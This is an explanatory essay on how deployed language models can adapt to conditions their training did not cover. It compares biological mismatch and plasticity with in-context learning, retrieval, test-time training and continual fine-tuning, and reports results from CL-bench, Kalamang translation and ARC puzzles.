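# Can AI systems adapt in use to tasks and conditions their training did not prepare them for?

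## What is mismatch, and how could an AI system correct it in use?

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code or commands by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed after the developer releases the model. The model is trained on past data, but the people, documents and software it encounters after release may differ from that data, and they keep changing while the weights do not. Adaptation in use is any change in a released system's behaviour that comes from what it encounters while working. Examples include following a correction that a user typed a minute ago and running on new weights trained on last month's jobs.

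Much of the research grew out of continual learning, the study of how a model can learn one task after another without losing the earlier ones. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning in Transition* that classical work in the field assumed three things: models learn before deployment, they store what they learn in their weights, and they learn by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the model's error. Newer methods drop one or more of these assumptions, so a survey of the field now has to cover memory files and search tools as well as training.

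### Mismatch in animals and in models

Biologists have long studied a similar problem called evolutionary mismatch. In *Evolutionary mismatch*, Manus (2018) says it occurs when gene variants that once helped an organism lose their advantage in a new environment, because environments can change faster than genes.

Cane toads created a mismatch for Australian predators. People brought the toads to Australia in 1935 to control pests, and they spread across the tropical north. When threatened, a cane toad exudes a powerful heart poison. Most Australian predators have no evolutionary history with such toads and die within minutes of trying to eat one. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) report in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* that some populations of freshwater crocodiles, which eat amphibians along with fish and prawns, have shrunk by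 more than 70%. Snapping up small amphibians was a good habit for the crocodiles as long as those amphibians were safe to eat.

For an AI system, mismatch is the loss of performance when a system shaped by one environment has to act in a different one. The shaping process, which plays the part of natural selection, has two stages. Developers first train a model to score better and better on a body of text and tasks. They then choose which candidate models to release and which to keep in service, largely by their test results. Both stages favour competence at tasks that somebody had already collected, and at other tasks only so far as they resemble those. The weights then stay fixed while the environment changes, for example when a software library renames its commands or a parliament amends a law.

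Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* proposes comparing the training of a neural network to evolution, and a person's learning to in-context learning, which means doing a task better because of examples, instructions or history in the input, with the weights unchanged. Training is a poor match for a person's learning because a network needs far more text than any human reads, and training it on one skill can wreck another. On this view, the slow stage compresses a vast amount of past experience, and the fast stage works from a handful of examples. There is also a mathematical link, since under certain assumptions the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness. Buckman notes that the analogy is imperfect, because large models have more parameters than human DNA can account for, and a model at the start of a session is far more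 capable than a newborn. The analogy helps show which process is slow and which is fast, but it is a weaker guide to what happens to a lesson after the fast process has produced it, where models and animals differ.

### Animals adapt in use too

An organism, like an AI system, can adjust to new conditions within its lifetime. Biologists use the term phenotypic plasticity for the capacity of one set of genes to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions. Learning is the most familiar kind.

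Crocodiles can learn to avoid toxic toads if they survive their first encounter with one. Ward-Fear and colleagues hung 2,395 toad carcasses along river gorges in north-western Australia, after cutting away the toxic parts and injecting the legs with a salt that causes nausea. Over five nights the crocodiles learned to leave the toads alone but kept eating chicken hung beside them. When live toads spread through the area, many crocodiles died at a site without baits and few died at the baited sites nearby. The comparison is limited because there was only one unbaited site, as the team thought it wrong to leave more animals unprotected. The result is consistent with findings on monitor lizards. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports that the lizards' willingness to eat toads disappears soon after the toads arrive and stays minimal for at least 80 years, although about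 40% of lizards that had never met a toad also refused one.

A naive crocodile that swallows an untreated toad has no chance to learn from the mistake. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* makes the general point that natural selection is often too slow for the changes humans cause, so learning may decide whether a population survives, but some traps give an animal only one chance to respond.

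Great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, offer an unusually good estimate of how much plasticity helps, because researchers have followed individual birds there for decades. The chicks depend on a short glut of caterpillars, which comes earlier in warm springs. A female lays about five days earlier for every extra degree of spring warmth, with no change in her genes. Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon (2013), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation*, put 51 years of data into a population model. With this flexibility, the population could keep up with sustained warming of 0.47°C a year. Without it, the limit was 0.028°C, just under the 0.030°C forecast for the site under high emissions, and the estimated chance of extinction rose from about one in a thousand to 60%. These model estimates assume that birds, caterpillars and trees will respond to unfamiliar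 heat as they have responded to familiar warmth. Later evidence is encouraging. López-Idiáquez, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Phenological plasticity enables thermal homeostasis in a wild bird population*, analysed more than 12,000 breeding attempts between 1965 and 2023. Spring at the site warmed by 1.88°C, the birds came to lay 16.5 days earlier, and the temperature they experienced while breeding hardly changed.

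A Dutch population of the same species also times its eggs by spring temperature, but Ramakers, Gienapp and Visser (2018), in *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope*, found that the best laying date for a given temperature shifted between 1973 and 2016. Birds that followed the old rule no longer laid at the best time. Selection favoured females with a different baseline date, but it produced only marginal genetic change. Plasticity is itself a product of selection, and it works as long as the cue still predicts the best response. Similarly, training creates a model's ability to learn from its input, and that ability works as long as the cues in the input keep the meaning they had in training. The predictability of the training data even affects whether a model comes to rely on its input or on its weights.

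Learning within a lifetime can also steer later selection, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this with a deliberately extreme simulation. Each organism has a tiny neural network with 20 possible connections. For each connection, a gene switches it on, switches it off, or leaves it for the organism to set by trial and error. Only one of the 2^20 arrangements, about a million, gives any benefit. Without learning, evolution has no partial improvements to select for, and in the simulations it never solved the problem. Even if an organism were born with the right arrangement, mating would break it up in later generations.

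Suppose an organism has ten of its genes right and the other ten open. Each random trial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of hitting the good arrangement, so the organism has about a 62% chance of finding it within a thousand trials. An organism with a wrong gene can never find it. Selection therefore favours the half-right genotype, and the right genes spread, although nothing the organism learned goes back into its genes. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes the effect as learning giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Hinton and Nowlan add in a footnote that the organism has to be able to recognise the good arrangement when it finds it, or learning does not help. A rough counterpart in AI would be a developer who tests candidate models with instructions and tools supplied, and so ends up releasing the ones that use them well.

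Both animals and AI systems adapt in use, and in both cases that ability is partly a product of selection. They differ in what can happen to the learned state afterwards. Hinton and Nowlan explain why an organism could hardly write its learning back into its genes even if biology offered a channel. It would have to work backwards through the complex process by which genes, development and learning produce a body and its behaviour. Developers can change a model much more easily, by training its weights directly, editing them, or replacing the model. A crocodile also can't copy what it has learned into other crocodiles, whereas an operator can take a useful note saved by one running instance, or a useful set of extra weights from a short training run, and give it to a thousand other instances the same day, along with any mistakes it contains.

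On the other hand, a crocodile that survives eating a poisonous toad remembers the experience when it meets another. By default, a language model starts each session from the same weights, so whatever it worked out in an earlier session is lost unless software saves it and loads it again.

### The four routes

That software is part of the harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, keeps its notes and manages its context, all without changing the model's weights. The context is the text or other input that the model can use while producing an answer, and its maximum size is the context window. Hou and colleagues sort what a harness holds into memory (records that persist from one call to the next), skills (tools or pieces of code that the model can call) and protocols (prompts, rule files and message formats). In Voyager, for instance, a language model writes code while exploring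 its environment and stores the code that works in a library for later tasks.

A released system can adapt in four ways, two through its context and two through further training. It can use what is already in its context. It can also use retrieval, which searches an outside store and adds the results to the context. Test-time training is a short run of training on the current task or input, and the result is often discarded afterwards. Continual fine-tuning makes repeated, lasting updates to the system's weights. Both kinds of training can leave the main model unchanged and adjust only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to it.

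| Route | What changes | How long it lasts | How fast it acts | What signal it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Only the model's input | Until the session ends or the text outgrows the window | Within the same answer | Instructions, examples or results that bear on the task |
| Retrieval | An outside store, and through it the input | As long as the store keeps the entry | As soon as a search finds the entry | A correct entry, and a query that matches it |
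| Test-time training | Some of the weights, or an adapter | Often only for the task in hand | After a short training run | Worked examples, the input's own text, or a score for the model's attempts |
| Continual fine-tuning | The released model's weights, or an adapter | Until later training overwrites it | After a round of collecting data, training and testing | New text, tasks with known answers, or rewards |

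The options in the table trade convenience against permanence. Hou and colleagues compare weights, external memory and context as places to keep what a system has learned. Weights are the hardest to change and give the most stable recall. Memory is easy to write and easy for a person to inspect, but every use depends on a search succeeding. Context is the quickest to change and the most volatile. The size of the window sets a hard limit on it, and there is a softer limit because models use information unevenly depending on where it sits in a long input. When a harness condenses a long history into a summary to save space, it can lose the reason for an earlier decision, and the system may then undo its own improvement without any sign that something went wrong.

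A system can do extra computation during use without adapting in any lasting sense. For example, it may sample twenty answers to a question and return the most common one. That answer may well be better, but, as Hou and colleagues note, the system is unchanged afterwards. In the survey, the term continual learning covers only methods that write something back, so that earlier inputs affect later behaviour. Sampled answers can also be used this way. One method in the survey, TTRL, treats agreement with the majority as a reward and trains the weights on it, so the model learns from questions for which nobody supplied an answer. Other methods train the model to predict the next word of the text it is processing. These signals are easy to obtain because they need no teacher, but Hinton and Nowlan's footnote applies to them, since a wrong answer earns the same reward as a right one when most of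 the samples agree on it.

Systems can also combine these routes or move a lesson from one to another. Hou and colleagues describe SKILL0, which first builds up skills in the harness and then trains them into the weights. This is roughly the transfer that Hinton and Nowlan thought was so hard for an organism. Researchers still disagree about whether a capable system needs to train skills into its weights or could do everything through context and retrieval.

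### How new is new?

Situations can be new to an AI system in very different ways, and a method of adapting that works in one may fail in another. For example, an assistant might write code for a shipping company.

1. *A new instance of a known task.* Someone asks for a routine that sorts delivery records by date. The records are new, but the training data held thousands of such routines.
2. *A new combination of known skills.* Someone asks for a program that reads contracts in Finnish, checks them against a customs table and draws a chart. Each part is familiar, though the training data may never have put them together.
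3. *A rule absent from training.* The company has its own scripting language, which it has never published. The assistant has to get the rules from a manual or from trial and error.
4. *A rule that contradicts training.* A public software library reverses the order of two inputs to a common function. The training data are full of examples in the old order.

The contradicting rule can do more harm than the unfamiliar scripting language, though it is easier to state. The assistant knows little about the scripting language, so its errors will probably show. When the inputs are reversed, it has a well-practised answer that is now wrong, and the code may run without raising an error. The crocodile had the same problem, because it habitually ate amphibians and had no reason to suspect this one. The Oxford great tits, by contrast, mostly faced new instances of a problem they could already solve.

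These degrees describe how far a task is from the training data, not how difficult it is. A very hard mathematics problem can be a new instance of a known type, while a child could learn the new order of the inputs. Outsiders can't always tell a new combination from an absent rule, because the difference depends on what the training data contained, and developers seldom disclose all of it.

### What "the gap" means

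The first criterion for identifying evolutionary mismatch in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* is that a condition should be more common or more severe in the novel environment than in the ancestral one. Since nobody can visit the ancestral environment, researchers use present-day subsistence societies as an imperfect stand-in. The comparison is easier for AI researchers, who can run the same weights on old and new tasks and compare the scores.

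A drop between the two still doesn't say how much training is to blame, because the new tasks may simply be harder for everybody. The better comparison is with a system prepared for the new conditions. Call its score *P*. Call the score of the released system without any adaptation *F*, and its score with adaptation *A*. Then *P* − *F* is the loss due to mismatch, *P* − *A* is the gap that remains after adaptation, and the share of the loss that adaptation has recovered is

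(*A* − *F*) / (*P* − *F*).

Suppose a system scores 80 on its old tasks and 50 on new ones, and a system trained for the new tasks scores 60 on them. Mismatch then accounts for 10 of the 30 lost points. If adaptation in use raises the first system's score from 50 to 57, it has recovered 7 of the 10 points lost to mismatch, even though the score is still far below 80.

The same calculation works for the Oxford birds, in days instead of points. The caterpillar peak moves 5.30 days earlier per degree of warming, and the average female lays 4.98 days earlier. A bird with no plasticity would be mistimed by the full 5.30 days, so plasticity recovers about 94% of the required shift and nearly closes the gap. This percentage doesn't directly measure how many chicks survive.

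For AI systems, *F* is usually the easiest of the three to get. If a system keeps notes from task to task, researchers can use a stateless baseline, which is the same system run on each task with no memory of earlier ones. *P* is harder to get because often nobody has trained a model for the new conditions, so researchers have to use a human expert, or a person given the same instructions as the system, instead. Adaptation looks weaker when compared with a strong expert than with a novice. If *P* is only a point or two above *F*, small measurement errors change the share a lot. *P* can also go out of date when conditions change quickly, since a system prepared for January's rules is no longer the right comparison once the rules change in March.

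## What does a model learn from the text in front of it?

Context is the quickest of the four routes, and it requires no further training. Suppose a prompt contains the lines "Peru: P4" and "Japan: J5", followed by "Norway:". The rule, which is not stated in the prompt, is to write the first letter of the name followed by the number of letters in it. A model that continues with "N6" has applied this rule without any change to its weights.

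Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the network computes a list of numbers called activations, which each layer updates. Attention heads within the layers score how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copy information from those with high scores. After the last layer, the activations at the final token determine the probabilities for the next token. Examples in a prompt change the output by changing the activations.

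Researchers have described this computation as copying patterns, as a kind of training inside the network, and as choosing among tasks from the model's training. These descriptions are partly compatible, since one network can have a circuit, an algorithm and a statistical rule that summarizes its behaviour. But they imply different limits on how far in-context learning can go beyond the training data.

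### Circuits that copy patterns

The best-understood mechanism completes repeated sequences. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that mentions "Michael Jordan" and later mentions "Michael" again. Many surnames could follow, but "Jordan" is now the best guess, and two attention heads in different layers produce it. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next token, so the activations at "Jordan" record that "Michael" came just before. At the second "Michael", the later head, called an induction head, gives a high attention score to the token that followed "Michael" last time and raises the probability of "Jordan". This takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "Jordan" and the second "Michael" at first share no information that a single head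 could match.

This circuit works on sequences that never occurred in training, so it is a simple case of learning something new. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) claimed more broadly that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, in both small and large models. The evidence from small models is good. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), induction heads emerge abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning improves sharply, and experiments that switch them off show that small models depend on them.

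In larger models a different kind of head seems to matter more. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, searched 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights for heads that carry a function vector, a compact summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then gave the model a prompt for the same task with the answers shuffled, which made the examples useless, and replaced the head's output with the average. If the right answer became more likely, the head was carrying the function vector.

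Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads and measured accuracy on prompts with ten worked examples. Disabling the function-vector heads hurt accuracy badly. When they disabled induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, models with more than a billion weights did about as well as when they disabled heads at random. Earlier studies reached a different conclusion mainly because those studies measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which does depend on induction heads. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and changed during training, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism. Their largest models are small by current standards, and knowing which heads carry a task summary doesn't show which tasks a model can summarise.

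### Gradient descent inside the network

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that a transformer's layers train a small internal model on the examples in the prompt. In linear regression, for instance, each example pairs a list of numbers **x** with a result *y*, and the task is to find the weights **w** for which **w**·**x** comes closest to *y*. Gradient descent starts with a guess at **w** and adjusts it step by step to reduce the errors on the examples. One layer of simplified attention can perform one of these steps, so a stack of layers can perform several.

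Most of the evidence comes from transformers trained on random regression problems, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes. Even in this setting, researchers disagree about which algorithm the networks learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which takes account of both the slope of the error and how that slope changes, and so needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. English text is very different from a regression problem, and the 2022 work only hypothesizes that language models use similar mechanisms.

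### Choosing among rules the model already has

The Bayesian account starts from the fact that documents in the training text tend to stick to one subject and one style. To predict the next token well, a network therefore has to infer what kind of document it is processing. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a prompt full of examples triggers the same inference, so that the model works out which hidden concept the examples share and continues accordingly. They trained networks on a small artificial dataset with this structure, and the networks learned in context.

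*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) gives the formula. For a context *x*, an output *y* and candidate concepts *c*,

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *c*) × *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over all *c*.

Each concept makes its own prediction, and the model averages the predictions, giving each concept more weight the better it explains the context.

Suppose the right rule starts with a weight of one in a million, and each example is four times as likely under that rule as under the alternatives. Each example multiplies the odds in the rule's favour by four. Four to the tenth power is 1,048,576, so ten examples bring the rule to about even odds.

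| Examples in the prompt | Weight on the right rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 15 | 99.9% |

Almost all of the visible change happens between the eighth and the twelfth example. Someone who stopped after five examples would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't learn the rule. The 2023 work on binary sequences suggests that real in-context learning may include sudden shifts like this.

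A low starting weight raises the number of examples needed only slightly, and even a rule that starts at one in a billion needs just five more. Weak examples are a bigger problem. If each one is only 1.5 times as likely under the right rule, it takes about 34 of them to overcome odds of a million to one.

A starting weight of exactly zero stays zero however many times it is multiplied by four. The model then puts its weight on whichever known rule fits least badly and may give a confident wrong answer. Later Bayesian models keep the assumption behind this limit. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that the model learns all its concepts during pretraining, the main stage of training on text, and that a prompt can only evoke them.

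The arithmetic is idealised. It treats the examples as independent, which implies that their order doesn't matter, but Xie and colleagues found that order affected the results even on their artificial data. It also leaves out step-by-step reasoning. A model can write out a possible rule, check it against the examples and revise it if it fails. Everything it writes becomes part of the context, so it can combine familiar parts into a rule that did not appear in its training.

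A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that every rule the model can write down had some tiny weight from the start. The formula would then still hold, but it would no longer predict which rules the model will find in a reasonable time, because the hard part would be searching for hypotheses rather than weighing them.

### How much variety training needs

Whether a model gives weight to an unfamiliar task depends on its training, and researchers can use regression problems to test how. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on problems with up to 16 examples, each containing eight input numbers. They varied how many different weight vectors **w** the training set contained, then tested the transformers on vectors outside that set.

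With few training tasks, a network behaved as the Bayesian account predicts for a learner that considers only those tasks. It averaged the vectors it had seen in training, weighted by how well each fit the examples, and did badly on new vectors. The behaviour changed between about 16,000 and 33,000 training tasks. Above that threshold, more training on the same finite set of tasks brought the networks closer to ridge regression, a standard method that can recover any **w** from the examples.

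The team called the result non-Bayesian, because the best strategy for the training set would have been to memorise the tasks in it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, disagree with the label. They treat the trained network as a mixture of two Bayesian predictors, one that considers only the tasks in the training set and one that considers the whole family they came from. Training sets the balance between the two, and in simplified notation

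log-odds of memorising = *γN*^(1−*α*) × Δ*L* − Δ*K*.

*N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much better memorising does than generalising on the training tasks, and Δ*K* is the penalty for its greater complexity, since a memorised list gets longer with every task. *γ* and *α* are fitted constants. Early in training the penalty is larger than the first term, so the network generalises. The first term grows with more training, and the network may switch to memorising. If there are enough tasks, the switch happens only after extremely long training.

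With only three fitted numbers, the theory predicted the outputs of small transformers very closely in regression, classification and a game of guessing the contents of an urn. In regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. Networks with wider layers memorised more, so a larger model doesn't automatically generalise better from the same tasks. The paper acknowledges that the theory was tested only where two predictors explain nearly everything, and on sequences like those in training.

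The spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied this spread for regression tasks, which can be pictured as directions on a globe, with the training tasks in a cap around the north pole and the test tasks around the south pole. Networks trained on a narrow cap learned a specialised method that failed on the test tasks. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from the pole, past the equator, networks trained on it learned a method that worked everywhere. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) found that a sharp transition with increasing diversity persists when the training tasks have more structure, and that its position doesn't depend on the test tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*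 (2026) proves, for a different notion of diversity, that a network can generalise to regions where the training tasks had zero probability.

These results limit what the one-in-a-million example implies. A model can give some weight to a task missing from its training data, provided the training tasks were varied enough to make a general method the simpler solution. But the proofs and thresholds concern families of related mathematical problems, and nobody knows how to measure the variety of tasks in a commercial model's training text.

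### Why a stable training environment makes context less useful

A model also has to use the context when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) borrowed a hypothesis from the biology of phenotypic plasticity, that natural selection should favour flexible responses when the environment varies and the cues are reliable, and fixed traits when the environment hardly changes. They trained small four-layer transformers in 819 runs with different combinations of stability and cue reliability.

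In one task, the network saw ten points from a wave-shaped curve and had to predict another point on it. The curve changed between rounds of training, quickly in some runs and slowly in others, and the amount of noise in the points also varied. The other task used 1,623 handwritten characters, each labelled 0 or 1. The prompt showed two labelled characters and then a new drawing of one of them, and the network had to give its label. It could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. The researchers varied how often the true labels changed and how often the prompt gave the right one.

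To see whether a network relied on its weights or its context, they gave it a noise-free prompt that conflicted with the latest state of its training environment. They scored its answer from 0 (pure reliance on weights) to 1 (pure reliance on context). In the curve task, the score fell as the environment became more stable, and in very stable conditions the networks relied on their weights no matter how clear the cues had been in training. In the character task, the reliability of the prompt labels mattered most over a wide range of stability, until each label had a 97.5% chance of surviving from one round to the next. Reliance on context then fell sharply as stability became perfect, except that networks whose prompts had always been correct could keep relying on them even when the labels never changed.

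Ku and colleagues explain the exception by how hard each strategy is to learn. Memorising 1,623 labels is slow and copying one from the prompt is easy, so networks in a stable environment used context first and shifted to their weights later. When the researchers cut the set to 100 characters, memorising became easy and the order reversed. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, in *Strategy Coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning*, also start from the finding that in-context learning can appear and then fade as training continues. People seem to be sensitive to similar features of their experience. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and a set of transformers on a rule-learning task. Changing the diversity and redundancy of the examples affected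 people and transformers in very similar ways.

The curves and characters are far simpler than language, as Ku and colleagues point out, and their comparison with biology concerns function, not mechanism. But the result matters for mismatch because a network trained in a very stable environment can lose the ability to adapt, giving the old answer even when the prompt plainly shows that the rule has changed. In a language model's training text, the capital of France is the same in almost every document, while the narrator's name changes from one to the next. If the finding carries over, models should resist correction about the capital and accept it easily about the narrator's name.

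### When the context contradicts training

Work on language models supports the same conclusion. Researchers create a knowledge conflict by putting a false statement, such as "London is the capital of France", before a factual question. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) describes a 2021 finding that models often answered with the memorised fact. Later work found that whether they do so depends partly on how prominent the subject is in the training data and partly on how the claim is expressed in the context.

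Following the context is sometimes a mistake. An assistant should use the new name of a renamed software command, but it shouldn't apply a rule from a few odd examples to a question about the real world. *When Context Misleads* (2026) introduces a test for this error. Each item gives examples that follow an artificial rule, then asks a question to which the ordinary rule applies. An answer that matches the artificial rule shows that the model inferred the rule correctly but used it in the wrong place. A model that is better at picking up rules could therefore score worse.

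The most demanding of these tests for written material is *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is built from 500 documents and 1,899 tasks. Experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country. For the rest, they altered real facts and definitions or chose specialised and recent content that training data barely cover. The documents contain everything needed to solve the tasks, whereas in interactive games with unknown rules a system has to gather its own evidence. To check that models couldn't rely on memory, the team also ran the tasks without the documents, and models solved under 1% of them.

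With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. To solve a task, an answer has to satisfy every item on a checklist, and the checklists average 16.6 items. A model that met each item 92% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about a quarter of such tasks, so the low scores don't mean that the models learned almost nothing. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan a drone delivery from an unfamiliar manual. It correctly refused to use a function that the manual didn't contain, but it left out the required airspace request and never filled in the drone and the destination.

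Models found it much harder to infer a law from data than to apply a written one. They solved about 11% of the tasks built around experimental data, observations or simulations, some six points below the other categories. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved looking up and applying explicit legal provisions. Scores also fell as the input grew longer. Step-by-step reasoning can in principle build new hypotheses, but more of it helped only modestly. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.2% to 23.7%, and GPT-5.2 gained little or scored lower in several areas. These models all predate the benchmark's release in February 2026, and newer ones may do better.

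### Learning a language from one grammar book

Linguists have only recently documented the Kalamang language, and it was absent from the training data of the models in the original test. In 2024 a team reported that a model with a long context window could translate between Kalamang and English after reading one grammar book. This looked like strong evidence that a model can learn from explanation, as an adult student does.

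In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the book the model was using. They separated its example sentences, each with an English translation, from its grammatical explanations, and gave the parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below use chrF++, which measures how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation.

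| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |

The book's examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English, at less than a fifth of the length. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book seems to have an advantage, but adding word-by-word annotations to the examples raised their score to 33.7, and the remaining difference wasn't significant. A prompt with just five example sentences scored 38.9, better than the whole book. A small translation model trained on the book's examples came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the book when translating into Kalamang.

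The explanations doubled the score of a model that had nothing else, but they added almost nothing once it also had the examples. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which had appeared in the model's training data. For Manchu, *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) selected only the grammar passages that applied to the sentence being translated. These passages helped in some cases, but the gains were still small compared with those from a dictionary and example sentences.

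These results may not generalise far, because the book describes Kalamang for linguists and doesn't teach it to learners, the Kalamang test has only 100 sentences, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model. Grammatical information also helped with grammatical tasks. When Aycock and colleagues asked the model to pick the well-formed sentence from a pair, a prompt built from a standardised description of the language's features did up to 3% better than the examples and up to 8% better than the whole book.

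The translation results are compatible with CL-bench, where explicit rules were easier for models than raw data, because the examples supply different things in each. A translated Kalamang sentence often contains words and phrases that the answer needs, so a model can reuse them without working out any grammar. A table of measurements contains no part of the law behind it, so the model has to infer the law before it can answer. Examples help more when a new case resembles them closely enough for reuse, and written rules help more when the model only has to find the right one and apply it.

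## When does training on the task in hand beat describing it in the prompt?

A translated Kalamang sentence helps with the next one because the two share words. In other sets of tasks, nothing carries over from one task to the next. One such set is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, which the machine-learning researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each task is a puzzle made of coloured grids, at most 30 cells by 30. The solver sees two to seven demonstrations, each an input grid with its output grid, and has to work out the rule that turns input into output and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle the loose cells might drop to the bottom of the grid, and in another the largest shape might take the colour of the smallest. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell has to be right.

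A model with the demonstrations in its prompt has the same information as a person looking at the puzzle, yet for years language models solved very few. Test-time training uses the demonstrations a second time, as data for a short training run. (Researchers also use the name for a family of long-context architectures, which treat a network's running memory as a small set of weights and update it to recall the text so far; those are a way to build a network, not a way to teach a finished one a new task.)

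### The algorithm

Three demonstrations are far too few to train on directly, so most of the work goes into making more.

1. Hide the output of one demonstration and keep the others as examples. This gives a practice puzzle whose answer is known. With three demonstrations there are three choices of which to hide and two orders for the remaining pair, which makes six practice puzzles.
2. Apply reversible transformations to all the grids of a practice puzzle at once. There are eight ways to turn or flip a square grid, so six puzzles become 48. Swapping the ten colours around multiplies these by up to 3.6 million, so in practice there is a cap.
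3. Train a LoRA adapter on the practice puzzles for a few steps and leave the main model alone.
4. Put the real demonstrations in the prompt and ask the adapted model for the answer. Repeat this with rotated and flipped versions of the puzzle, turn each answer back, and submit the two most common ones.
5. Discard the adapter.

Step 3 minimises the ordinary training loss of a language model. Write a practice puzzle as a sequence of pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*_K, *y*_K), with the hidden output last. The loss is

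*L*(*θ*) = − Σ log *p*_θ(*y*_k | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*_(k−1), *y*_(k−1), *x*_k), summed over *k* = 2 to *K*,

where *θ* stands for the adapter's weights. Each term is a penalty for giving the right output a low probability after reading the pairs before it. A probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The sum starts at the second pair because nobody can infer the rule before seeing one example.

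Rotating the grids can change the rule. If cells fall in the original, they move sideways in the rotated copy. This does no harm, because every grid in the copy is rotated the same way, so the copy's examples and answer still follow one rule. The model therefore learns a small family of rules related to the right one from the practice set.

### The first results on language models

MindsAI, a competition team, had used test-time training on ARC privately since 2023. The standard public account is *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, which Akyürek, Damani and colleagues first posted in November 2024. They started by fine-tuning a one-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama on synthetic puzzles, because it did poorly without this preparation. On 80 puzzles from the public evaluation set, the fine-tuned model solved 5 with the demonstrations in its prompt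 and 29 after test-time training. The paper gives these numbers as 5% and 29%, but elsewhere it describes the 29 as a count of tasks, which would make the rates about 6% and 36%.

The team then removed one component at a time. The counts below follow from the drops they report.

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Loss only on the hidden output, not on the other examples' outputs | 26 |
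| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single pairs, with no other examples in the prompt | 18 |
| No transformations | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The row for single pairs shows that test-time training works best when combined with in-context learning. When the team trained the model to map each input straight to its output, without examples first, it had 38% fewer successes. Training in the same format as the final question, with examples first, seems to help the model use examples better.

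The shared adapter still solved 22 puzzles, so 17 of the 24 extra successes came without a separate adapter for each puzzle. This also suggests that part of the benefit may be general practice at puzzles of this kind. But the shared adapter trained on each puzzle's demonstrations before attempting it, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of general practice.

On the full set of 400 public puzzles, training on the task in hand raised the score of the team's own model, which has eight billion weights, from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same procedure brought BARC, a model also with eight billion weights that another group had fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles, to 53.0%. Adding a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles raised the total to about 62%. The average person in a separate study scored 60.2%.

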